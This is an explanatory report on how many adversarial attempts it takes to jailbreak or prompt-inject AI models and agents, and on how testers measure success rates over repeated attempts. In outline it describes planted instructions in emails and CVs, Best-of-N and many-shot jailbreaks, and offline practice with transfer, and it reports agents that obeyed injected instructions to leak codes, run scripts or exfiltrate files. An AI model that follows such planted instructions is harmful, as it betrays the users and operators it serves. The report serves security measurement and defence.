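# How many adversarial inputs it takes to cause serious failures in deployed AI systems

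## Attempts, attacks and serious failures

An adversarial input is a text, image, file or web page that someone has designed to make an AI system break its rules or act against its user's interests. Most of the systems concerned run on large language models, which are programs trained to continue a text. The systems range from chat assistants and customer-service bots to software that handles a person's email or edits a company's code. Published figures for how many adversarial inputs an attacker needs to cause a serious failure range from one to many thousands.

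Both ends of that range can be correct, even for the same attack. If an attacker spends a month on thousands of failed drafts and then sends one message that works, the victim counts one attempt and the attacker counts thousands. A tester who sends 10,000 messages and breaks through 50 times can report a success rate of 0.5 percent. If those 50 successes cover every task in the test, the tester can also truthfully report that the system failed on 100 percent of tasks.

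### Jailbreaks, injections and agents

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give a user help its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a reading assistant trained not to give spoilers might reveal the ending of a detective novel when a user asks for a book report. A direct prompt injection is a user message that overrides the instructions of the operator, the company that set the system up, such as when a shoe shop's bot told to discuss only shoes writes a sonnet because a customer typed that the rule no longer applied. In an indirect prompt injection, the hostile instructions are in something the system reads, such as an email or a web page, and the person who wrote them may never use the system.

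One product can be open to both direct and indirect injection. *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins et al., 2024) describes an app that searches a user's inbox. A user could type a query that makes the model reveal the operator's instructions, and a spammer could send an email containing an instruction to list that email first. Jailbreaks and direct injections also overlap, since some jailbreaks work by imitating a source with more authority than the user.

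An agent is an AI system that acts through tools. If a user asks it to arrange a dinner, it reads the calendar, picks an evening and sends the invitations itself.

Prompt injection is possible because a language model has no firm boundary between instructions and data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs, where one candidate hides a line of text in the CV telling the tool to approve it. Databases once had a similar flaw, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a command. Programmers can prevent this completely by passing user text through a channel that the database never interprets as a command. A language model instead receives everything as one stream of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one.

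Developers label the parts of a model's input to show whether they come from the operator, the user or a tool. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how reliably models track these labels. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise each label from the model's internal activity. They used identical passages of web text wrapped in different labels, so the probes could learn only from the label. When text sounded like a user but was labelled as a tool's, the probes mostly classified it as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where this confusion was lowest to 70 percent where it was highest. This is a correlation, but a further experiment suggests that the confusion helps cause the failures. When the researchers reworded one type of forged text in a neutral style,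 keeping its argument, the success rate fell from 61 percent to 10 percent.

David C concludes that developers may never fully remove the weakness. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that OpenAI has said much the same about AI browsers. Companies therefore filter inputs and outputs, monitor their systems, and require a person to confirm some actions. Most of these safeguards lower an attacker's chance of success without bringing it to zero, so the number of tries matters a great deal.

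### What testers count

An attempt is one adversarial input that the system receives and answers, whether or not it succeeds. A turn is one message and its reply within a conversation, and a single attack may take several turns. "Session" is a looser term that can mean one conversation, an afternoon of conversations, or an agent's whole run on one request, including dozens of tool calls and web pages. A scenario is a fixed test task with a fixed harmful goal, on which testers may make any number of attempts.

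These units give very different numbers for the same events. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, let competitors try an attack privately as often as they liked before submitting it for judging, so the 8,648 successes were 3 percent of all attempts and 13 percent of submissions. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of attempts, an average of at least 25 attempts per request, so a success rate per request would measure something different from a success rate per attempt.

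Some testers measure time rather than attempts. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months of work with the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body. The institute later broke OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in less than six hours, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Both figures are for universal attacks, in which one pattern works across many requests with little change. Such attacks are harder to achieve than a single bad answer. Hours don't convert into attempts at a fixed rate, because a person typing by hand might make twenty in an hour and a program thousands.

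### Resending, refining and building up

A single-shot attack gives the target one adversarial input. An attack that uses more than one is iterated, and the repetition can take three different forms.

The crudest is to send the same thing again. A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a request that it refuses once may get through on the fifth try. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, took 160 supposedly forbidden questions from an earlier study and put them, with no jailbreak whatever, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an old open model. They collected 50 replies to each question with the randomness turned up high. For 83 percent of the questions, at least one reply counted as a success. The earlier study had reported 31 percent for one reply per question. (Many of the questions were fairly innocent, so 83 percent is no measure of danger,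 but the jump from 31 shows what patience alone can do.)

Refining means changing the input after seeing the reply. In the online game behind *Tensor Trust*, players attacked each other's password-protected bots. They couldn't see the instructions guarding a bot, but they could see its replies, and many used one message to coax out the password and a second to enter it. Attackers can learn from a failed attempt, so the hundredth try may be much better than the first. An adaptive attacker is a person or program that refines its attacks in this way against the particular defence under test. A fixed attack set is a stored collection of attacks that testers replay unchanged against every system. This makes systems easy to compare, but the results are a poor guide to what a determined person could achieve.

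An attacker can also build up an attack over several turns of one conversation, with each message relying on what the model has already agreed to. No single message has to look hostile. A ten-turn attack counts as one attack, not ten attempts, whether it succeeds or fails. Dziemian and colleagues gave attackers one injection and the agent one turn in each attempt, so their rates don't cover multi-turn attacks.

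### Preparation attempts and delivered inputs

Suppose an attacker wants a stranger's email assistant to forward a private message. She opens her own account with the same assistant and, over two weeks, sends herself 3,000 test emails. One of them works. She sends it to the victim, whose assistant reads it and forwards the private message.

The attacker made 3,000 preparation attempts but delivered only one input to the victim's system. This is a single-shot attack from the victim's side, so a defence that locks an account after ten suspicious emails would not have slowed it. The assistant's provider could in principle notice 3,000 strange emails on one account. But the attacker may instead practise on a model that she runs on her own computer and rely on transfer, where an attack developed against one model also succeeds against another. David C advises companies to watch for failed tool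 calls, because attackers will probably have to refine their inputs, but this helps only if they do so on a system the defender can see.

If one of 3,000 draft emails succeeds, its chance of working on the victim may also be much higher than one in 3,000. It may work most of the time if it was better than the other drafts, but it will almost certainly fail the next time if all the drafts were equally weak and it got lucky. The attacker can easily find out by sending it to herself another twenty times. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, though at least half worked again for the Claude and GPT families. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, a scheme for outside researchers to report flaws, similarly counts text that hijacks someone else's agent only if it does so at least 50 percent of the time.

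Headlines about "one prompt" often leave out how many prompts were tried before one worked. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) asked researchers for one universal jailbreak that would get answers to all ten of its biology and chemistry questions. A winning entry would be a single prompt, even if its author had discarded hundreds of others.

### What makes a failure serious

A serious failure is a breach with real consequences: leaked private data, an unauthorised action, code run on someone's machine, or substantial help with grave harm. Its severity depends mainly on what happened, whether anyone can undo it and how many people it affects. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) adds two factors: whether anyone could notice before the harm was done, and how far the agent was acting on its own.

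Two published scales help to separate cases. Microsoft (2023) announced a severity classification for flaws in its AI products, to give its engineers and outside researchers a common vocabulary. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, grades the worst thing an agent actually did, from L0 (nothing harmful) through L3 (irreversible, but confined to the user) and L4 (reaching another person or shared files) to L5 (giving someone new access) and L6 (a chain of worsening actions). Four simple failures would come out roughly like this:

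| Failure | Can anyone undo it? | Who suffers | Microsoft's class | Owiredu-Ashley's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rude reply | An apology usually does | One user | Content issue | L0 |
| A leaked system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions) | No | The operator, slightly | Not in scope | L0 |
| A leaked customer file | No | The customer and the company | Critical if the victim need not click anything, otherwise Important | L4 |
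| A deleted drive | Only from a backup | The user, or everyone who shares the drive | As for the customer file | L3, or L4 for a shared drive |

Leaked system prompts often make the news, but both companies that have published a view treat such leaks as minor. Anthropic notes in a July 2026 post on the safeguards of its Claude Fable 5 model that it publishes its own system prompts. The ordering of the L-scale is more debatable. It ranks an unwanted calendar invitation to one outsider as more serious than the loss of ten years of a user's photographs, because it puts reach above permanence and ignores quantity.

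Owiredu-Ashley's experiments show that a yes-or-no count of successes can miss attacks that worked. When he blocked an agent's riskier tools, the measured success rate dropped from 40 percent to zero. In one run, though, the agent had still passed information to the attacker through a calendar invitation, which the test's success check did not cover. This was one run in a small study on a weak model, so it shows only that such gaps exist. Higher stakes also do not reliably make agents careful. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) found that agents carried out planted instructions in 12.2 percent of runs when these moved money or credentials, compared with 16.4 percent when they called for something reversible, such as a changed setting.

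Jailbreaks need a different measure of severity, since the harm comes later, from what the user does with the answer. Anthropic's draft scale, which covers only cyberattacks, runs from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack and how easily others could find it. The same answer can become less severe over time. A model that found the Log4Shell software flaw in 2021 would have given the user something dangerous, but the same finding scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Anthropic says that the field has no agreed framework. Gleave, whose organisation FAR.AI tests models before release, complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that the labs contest how severe his team's findings are.

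### Reading a success rate

An attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by a stated total. Success within *k* attempts is the chance that at least one of *k* tries at the same goal succeeds, and it rises quickly with *k*. If each try is independent, an attack that works 1 percent of the time has about a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

One research team reported 89 percent success for its own jailbreak method on a Llama 2 model and 31 percent for a well-known rival, and concluded that its own was better. Chouldechova and colleagues examined what each figure counted. The team's method drew 392 replies per question and used a scoring program to pick the most promising one, while the rival got only one reply. That one reply came after 500 rounds of automated refinement, which the 31 percent doesn't reflect. Because the two figures measure different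 things, they don't show which method is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues add that many papers use "attack success rate" to mean the share of goals reached rather than the share of attacks that worked, and often omit the number of tries per goal.

The choice of goals also matters, because getting a model to answer some questions hardly counts as breaking it. The 160 "harmful" questions that the Microsoft-led team examined included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and only one of ten questions on political activities clearly broke the relevant OpenAI policy.

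Someone, or more often another language model, has to judge whether each reply counts as a successful attack. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, from a vendor of testing software, gives an example adapted from Chouldechova and colleagues. Two systems each fail on half of the attacks. On the first system's replies, the judge catches 76 percent of the real successes and wrongly flags 16 percent of the harmless replies, so the measured success rate is 46 percent. On the second system's replies, it catches 90 percent and wrongly flags 30 percent, so the measured rate is 60 percent. The second system looks less safe, although the two are equally weak and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on both.

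## How the chance of a break grows with repeated attempts

The easiest way to work out success within *k* attempts is to start from failure. Suppose that every attempt at a goal has the same chance *p* of working, and that the result of one attempt has no effect on the next. One attempt fails with chance 1 − *p*, two in a row fail with chance (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*), and so on. The attacker succeeds unless every attempt fails, so:

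success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The average number of attempts needed for the first success is 1/*p*. An attack that works one time in twenty takes 20 attempts on average, but the number varies widely. Slightly more than half of attackers would succeed by the 14th attempt, and 36 percent would still be trying after the 20th. If the attempts differ in strength, the chance of at least one success is one minus the product of their separate chances of failure.

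The formula suits an attacker who resends one request or varies it at random. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked it request by request, using records of repeated jailbreak attempts on Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama models. For each single request, the chance that every attempt had failed shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts: each extra attempt removed the same fraction of whatever chance of failure was left. (This is a weaker check than it looks. Researchers usually estimate success within *k* attempts by drawing *k* results at random from a larger pool, which builds in some of the independence.)

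### The Claude Opus 4.5 figures

The formula is much less accurate for success rates averaged over many scenarios. In November 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 along with results from the security firm Gray Swan, which had attacked the model while it worked as an agent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred. With *p* at 4.7 percent and independent attempts, the formula predicts 38 percent at ten, which is a little high, and 99 percent at a hundred, when in fact attacks failed in more than a third of scenarios.

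*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the benchmark that the attacks came from. It contains 4,700 attacks selected from entries to a public competition, or about 107 for each of 44 target behaviours, such as disclosing someone else's medical records. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model, Gray Swan chose attacks that had already worked on several models. The 4.7 percent success rate is therefore for a strong, proven attack, and an average attacker's first draft would presumably do worse. An adaptive attacker might do better, though, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed. Anthropic charts one set of results for indirect injections alone and another that adds direct injections and jailbreaks, and The Decoder's article does not specify which set its numbers come from.

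### Easy scenarios and nearly immune ones

The most likely reason for the gap is that some scenarios break after a few attempts and others hardly ever do, so no single *p* describes them all.

A made-up example with only two groups of scenarios comes close to the real numbers. In this example, 60 percent of scenarios are fairly easy to break, with a 7.8 percent chance on each attempt, and the other 40 percent are nearly immune, with a 0.08 percent chance. The average on the first attempt is still 4.7 percent. The last column of the table shows a variant in which 63 percent of scenarios have a 7.5 percent chance of breaking on each attempt and the rest never break.

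| Attempts | Reported for Opus 4.5 | All scenarios alike | 40% nearly immune | 37% fully immune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 33.7% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.1% | 63.0% |
| 1,000 | not reported | over 99.9% | 82% | 63% |

In the nearly immune version, the attacker breaks the easy scenarios first and is left with harder ones. The chance that the next attempt breaks a given unbroken scenario therefore falls from 4.7 percent at the start to 3.2 percent after ten attempts and 0.08 percent after a hundred, even though the model's defences haven't changed.

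The 1/*p* rule also fails when rates vary this much between scenarios. Dividing 1 by the average rate of 4.7 percent suggests that a break takes 21 attempts. But an easy scenario takes 13 attempts on average and a nearly immune one takes 1,250, so the overall average is about 500. If the nearly immune scenarios were fully immune, the average would be infinite. The easy group's average is the relevant one for an attacker who doesn't care which scenario breaks, but an attacker who needs a particular scenario could face an average of either 13 or 1,250 attempts.

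The last two columns agree closely up to a hundred attempts but differ by 19 points at a thousand. Three data points are too few to show which is more accurate, and there are surely more than two kinds of scenario. "Immune" also means immune only to the attacks in the pool. Many stored attacks share an approach, so a scenario that resists one may well resist similar ones and still fail against a new approach. Anthropic expects determined attackers who have time to work on specific weaknesses to do better than the benchmark.

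A second test in the same document shows a similar shortfall. It used Gray Swan's Shade, an automated adaptive attacker, to try indirect prompt injections on a coding agent. With extended thinking (the model reasons at length before it acts), the success rate against Opus 4.5 was 0.3 percent for one attempt and 10.0 percent for 200. With an independent 0.3 percent chance of success on each attempt, the rate for 200 would have been about 45 percent. Shade refines its attacks as it goes, which should have raised the rate further, so the successes were probably concentrated in a few weak scenarios.

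### Why the average follows a power law

Older models have been tested with many more attempts. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made up to 10,000 variants of each of 159 harmful requests by randomly changing features such as capitalization and spelling. They sent the variants to the leading models of the time and read the replies that a grading program had flagged. A single unaltered request got a harmful answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.6 percent of the time. Trying 100 variants produced a harmful answer for 41 percent of requests, and trying 10,000 did so for 78 percent. If all the requests had been equally hard, 41 percent at 100 variants would have meant more than 99 percent at 1,000.

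For most of the models, the results lay close to a power law:

−log(success within N attempts) = a × N^(−b)

Here *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. Once most requests have been broken, the left-hand side is nearly equal to the share still unbroken, so every tenfold increase in attempts divides that share by the same factor. If *b* is 0.3, the factor is two, so going from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 halves the unbroken share, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 halves it again.

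For any single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, which is far faster than any power law, yet the average over requests shrinks slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that this happens because requests vary in how likely they are to break on each attempt. After *k* attempts, nearly all the requests whose chance per attempt is well above 1/*k* have been broken, and nearly all those well below 1/*k* have not. The unbroken share is therefore roughly the share of requests with a chance below 1/*k*. Suppose that half of all requests have a chance below 1 in 10, a quarter below 1 in 100 and an eighth below 1 in 1,000. Then about a half, a quarter and an eighth will remain unbroken after 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, which is a power law with *b* of about 0.3.

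If the density of requests with a per-attempt chance *p* of a break is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero, adding up their separate failure curves gives an unbroken share proportional to k^(−b) after *k* attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law appears only if the density has this shape. In the simplest case, the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the unbroken share is exactly 1/(*k* + 1).

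An exception in the 2024 data supports this explanation. The success rate against Llama 3 8B, a small open model, rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found that all 159 requests succeeded against it within the attempts allowed, so there was no tail of very hard requests to slow the rise in the average success rate.

The number of attempts needed also depends heavily on what the attacker sends. Hughes and colleagues compared their random variants with sending the unaltered text 500 times. The variants succeeded on 24 percent of requests for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 56 percent for GPT-4o and 68 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, between 3.5 and 22 times as many as resending the unaltered text. When they sent a successful variant again, it worked only about a fifth of the time. Combining the variants with a second jailbreak technique, which fills the prompt with many examples of a model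 complying, cut the attempts needed for 74 percent success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6,000 to 274.

Because of these differences, an attack that works better on a single attempt may work worse over twenty. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared random variants with a stronger automated method on GPT-4.1-mini. The stronger method led at one attempt, but the random variants had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A tester who compares attacks or models on single attempts could easily rank them wrongly for an attacker who tries many times.

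Feng and colleagues also offer a way to predict the later part of the curve. They try each request 100 times and use the counts to fit a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the spread of success chances. One of its two parameters, α, describes how many very hard requests there are, and takes the place of *b* in the power law. The forecast starts from the measured result at *n* attempts and shrinks the unbroken share from there:

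unbroken share at N attempts = unbroken share at n attempts × (n/N)^α

This method used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points according to the paper's abstract (its introduction gives 1.25). A simpler baseline was off by 12.04 points. The fitted α applies only to one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests, so a tester has to fit it again when any of these changes.

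### Whether growth turns exponential

A power law implies that there are always some requests hard enough to hold out for a very long time. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong enough attack removes them. Their formula for the unbroken share after many attempts has two factors that shrink:

unbroken share ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

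The middle factor is the familiar power law, with ν in place of *b*. The last factor is exponential, and its strength μ depends on the safest request in the population. If some requests come arbitrarily close to a 100 percent chance of a safe answer, μ is zero and only the power law remains. Otherwise, μ is above zero and the exponential factor eventually dominates. For the small model Llama 3.2 3B under one automated attack, Halder and colleagues put the highest chance of a safe answer at about 90 percent. At that rate, fewer than 1 percent of even the safest requests would go 44 attempts without an unsafe answer.

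The derivation assumes only that, at the safest edge of the distribution, the share of requests within a small distance of the maximum follows a power of that distance. To explain why an attack would move the edge, Halder and colleagues built a simplified model of text generation from spin-glass theory, the physics of disordered magnets. A response in this model is a long string of tokens that each take one of two values, like tiny magnets pointing up or down. The prompt sets random couplings between the tokens, which create a landscape with many valleys, and responses mostly settle in the deep ones. A "teacher" copy of the system determines which valleys count as unsafe. The attack acts on a "student" copy as a magnetic field that pulls responses towards an unsafe valley. If the field is weak, some prompts remain almost perfectly safe and the power law still holds, but a strong field leaves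 no such prompts and growth becomes exponential.

The theory assumes two-valued tokens and a single unsafe direction that an attack lines up with perfectly, and real language models have neither. Its results also hold only in the limit of very long responses, and the exponential one also assumes that chance variation between prompts averages out. The experiments therefore matter more. Halder and colleagues attacked open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using two automated jailbreak methods and two standard sets of harmful requests. The curves looked like power laws without an attack and bent downwards under attack. On a stronger OpenAI model, listed in the paper as GPT-Turbo-4.5, the power law persisted under attack. In a summary for Harvard's Kempner Institute, Halder and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the attack relative to the model's safety training. They describe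 the match between theory and experiment as qualitative, and did not test models with added safeguards.

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes both the power law and the crossover. He attacked five open models with up to 9 billion parameters. He mostly added random noise to the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model, which requires direct access to the model, but he found the same pattern when he altered characters instead. On two Qwen models, he made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 400 requests. A power law has a constant exponent, but the exponent he measured rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off. Biroli proposes instead that there are fewer extremely hard requests than a power law would need, so the curve keeps getting steeper. That would also explain why Hughes and colleagues, who extended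 a power law from 1,000 attempts to 10,000, forecast success rates that were too low for the models that ended up with the highest rates.

Biroli thinks the exponential stage comes from the finite size of the test set. Once attacks have succeeded on all but the hardest of the 400 requests, the average follows that request's failure curve, which is exponential whatever the wider population looks like. When he repeated the analysis on random subsets, the curve became exponential earlier for smaller subsets, as expected from this explanation.

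This doesn't fully refute Halder and colleagues. A stronger attack makes every request easier, so the hardest one in the set succeeds after fewer attempts and the bend appears earlier under either theory. Telling the theories apart would require a much larger set of requests, to test whether the bend appears later as the set grows. The dispute matters to a developer who wants to know whether some requests will keep failing through any realistic number of attempts. It hardly matters to an attacker with one fixed request, because the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially under both theories.

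Biroli's numbers depend heavily on how replies are judged. When people checked a sample of replies from one model, they found only 14 percent of those flagged by his main judge to be harmful, compared with 79 percent for a stricter judge. Under the stricter labels, up to 43 of the 400 requests remained unbroken after all 10,000 attempts. His five-parameter formula still extrapolated well from 100 attempts to 10,000, predicting the share of unbroken requests to within a factor of about 1.2 under all the labels. The Beta method of Feng and colleagues was off by a factor of up to 2, and a plain power law by up to 20.

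Under his formula, two models can have requests that are equally hard on average (on a logarithmic scale) but differ in how much that difficulty varies. The model with more variation is weaker against an attacker with a few attempts, because it has more easy requests, and stronger against one with thousands, because it has more extremely hard ones.

### What zero successes prove

If testers make a large number *n* of independent attempts and none succeeds, the upper limit on the true success rate, at 95 percent confidence, is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

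A tester who sees no breaks in 100 attempts can't rule out a success rate of 3 percent. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts of the same kind has a 95 percent chance of at least one success. To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000, the tester would need about 300,000 attempts without a break.

The rule also requires the attempts to be independent and the judge to be reliable. If the judge catches only three-quarters of real successes, the limit rises by a third, to 4/*n*. Independence is the harder condition to meet. Anthropic reports that the Shade attacker had no success at all against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking in a test of computer use, where the agent operates a computer on someone's behalf, even after 200 attempts and with the extra safeguards off. The other 200-attempt percentages in that test are all multiples of one-fourteenth, which suggests 14 scenarios and so about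 2,800 attempts. Treated as independent, 2,800 failures would put the limit near 0.1 percent per attempt. But 200 attempts on the same scenario are far from independent. If the question is what share of scenarios would fall to such an attacker, the sample is only 14, and the upper limit is about 19 percent. (The rule of three gives 21 percent here, as it is a little rough for small samples.)

Zero successes also do not show how a system would withstand different attacks, or how it would perform if set up differently. With extended thinking off, the same attacker broke the same model in 28.6 percent of scenarios within 200 attempts. Anthropic concluded that the test had become too easy for the model and needed stronger attacks.

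### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

The rule of three treats all failed attempts alike. If neither query draws a harmful reply during the test, one that would do so once in a thousand tries counts the same as one that would do so once in a trillion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences in probability to predict failures that have not yet happened. The team, most of whom worked at Anthropic, wanted to address the gap between the hundreds or thousands of queries developers use in testing and the billions users send.

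For each test query, the researchers estimate the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query draws the unwanted behaviour. They can do this by sending the query many times or, with much less computation, by reading off the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. They then keep the ten highest values and convert each to a score, −log(−log *p*). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest members of a sample, suggests that these top scores should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. Extending the line gives a forecast of the top scores for a larger number of queries.

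Suppose the worst query in a hundred has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of triggering the behaviour, and the worst in a thousand has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The tenfold increase in queries has halved the logarithm of the chance. If this pattern continues, the worst query in 10,000 will have a chance of about 3 percent, and the worst in 100,000 a chance of about 18 percent. A test of 1,000 queries with one reply each would most likely have shown nothing wrong.

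Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tried to predict the worst query in a large batch from a small one. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all the batch sizes and models they tried, 72 percent were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so a minority of forecasts must have missed badly. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous mistake because it makes a model look safer than it is.

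Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence. This is a poor measure of useful help because a model could give the same information in many other ways. A smaller experiment sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. Its forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and they were right 75 percent of the time about whether the worst query would succeed on more than half of its tries.

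These forecasts depend on the opposite end of the distribution from the power law. The hardest requests shape the curves of Hughes and colleagues because they hold up an attacker with one fixed goal. A developer who worries about any failure among a huge number of queries has to watch the ones most likely to produce a harmful reply, though even these don't need to be very effective individually. If 100,000 different queries each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is 86 percent.

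The method has had only modest testing so far. The largest batches were at most a thousand times the size of the samples, a much smaller increase than going from a test to billions of real queries, and each forecast used ten data points. Jones and colleagues also drew the samples and the larger batches from the same source. Their forecasts estimate how much the risk grows when people send more of the same kind of query. They don't cover attackers who adapt by inventing better queries, which the team leaves to later work.

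## Tests that report success after one, ten or a hundred attempts

In January 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes an early test of repeated attacks on an AI agent. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which at the time resisted indirect prompt injection better than most models. Attacks succeeded 57 percent of the time with one attempt and 80 percent of the time with 25 attempts.

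The testers used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces that researchers at ETH Zurich built to measure this kind of attack. The agent gets mock tools for office work, travel, Slack or banking. In each scenario, a user gives the agent an ordinary task, and the data it reads while working contains an instruction to do something else. The attacker succeeds if the agent carries out that instruction. This is easier to judge than whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, because a program can check whether the agent sent an email or deleted a file.

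The 57 percent is an average over five planted tasks that differed widely in severity and in how often the agent carried them out. The mildest was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another was to send the stranger a two-factor login code, and the most elaborate was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The agent often ran a malicious script, which CAISI considers especially risky because the script could enable many further attacks. It stole files far less often.

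If every case had had the same 57 percent chance of breaking on each attempt, 25 attempts would have broken practically all of them, so about a fifth must have been close to immune to these attacks. More than two-thirds of the cases that broke within 25 attempts broke on the first, so further attempts gained the attacker fairly little against this model.

The choice of attack made a bigger difference. The strongest of AgentDojo's own attacks worked 11 percent of the time. Red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for the same model and tried them on user tasks they had held back. The best new attack worked 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also succeeded in the three simulated workplaces they weren't designed for. A company that had seen only the 11 percent figure would have badly underestimated its risk.

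### Stored attacks and generated attacks

CAISI ran each attack 25 times, which mainly measures how much the agent's randomness helps the attacker. Later tests mostly use either a stored collection of attacks or a program that generates new ones, and "within *k* attempts" means something different in each.

Suppose that a scenario comes with 40 stored attacks and that two of them work. An attacker who picks one at random has a 5 percent chance of success. An attacker who picks 15 different ones has a 62 percent chance that they include at least one of the two. In general, if *c* of *n* stored attacks work, then:

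success within k attempts = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The tester can run every stored attack once, apply the formula to each scenario and take the average. No attacker actually makes 15 attempts in a row, so the fifteenth attempt is not adjusted based on the results of the first fourteen. The curve also cannot rise above the share of scenarios for which the collection contains a working attack, and it approaches that share as *k* nears *n*, the size of the collection.

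A program that generates attacks makes its attempts in sequence. Anthropic's main program of this kind is Shade, an adaptive attacker from Gray Swan, which gets 200 attempts at each scenario. The "200 attempts" result is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (the document that describes the model's abilities and safety tests), Anthropic gives an attack success rate of 7.03 percent in coding for "1 attempt". Its later card for Opus 5 gives the same 7.03 percent as the share of all attempts that succeeded. The figure is therefore an average over 200 attempts at each scenario, and it doesn't show how often the attacker's first attempt worked.

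### Coding agents

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, produced very different results in two settings. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports from its system card that attacks on the model as a coding agent had a success rate of 0 percent over 200 attempts. When the model used a computer through its graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt worked 17.8 percent of the time, and the rate reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced this last figure to 57.1 percent. (The two percentages correspond to 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number that Anthropic used in its later cards.)

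Shade could not break Anthropic's latest models in coding, so Gray Swan trained a stronger attacker against Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and older models. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that the new attacker succeeded within 200 attempts in 57.5 percent of 40 coding scenarios against Opus 4.8 with extended thinking, and in 95 percent without it. Against Sonnet 4.6 with thinking, it succeeded in 90 percent. It failed in all 8,000 attempts against Claude Mythos Preview with thinking. Anthropic's table has no row for Opus 4.6, but a weak attacker seems likely to explain much of February's zero in coding.

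In the same tests, a safeguard helped a great deal against one attempt but very little against 200. Anthropic's probes are small detectors that use the model's internal activity to spot planted instructions in whatever a tool returns, before the model acts on them. For Sonnet 4.6 without thinking, they cut the success rate per attempt from 45.26 percent to 8.70 percent, but the attacker still broke all 40 scenarios within 200 attempts. A user whose agent meets one hostile file would be about five times safer with the probes, but they would offer little protection against an attacker who could keep trying unnoticed.

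Stricter filters would block more attacks but also more harmless text. With safeguards on, 2.09 percent of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, compared with 0.43 percent against its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Anthropic acknowledges the slight regression but believes the newer model better balances robustness and false alarms.

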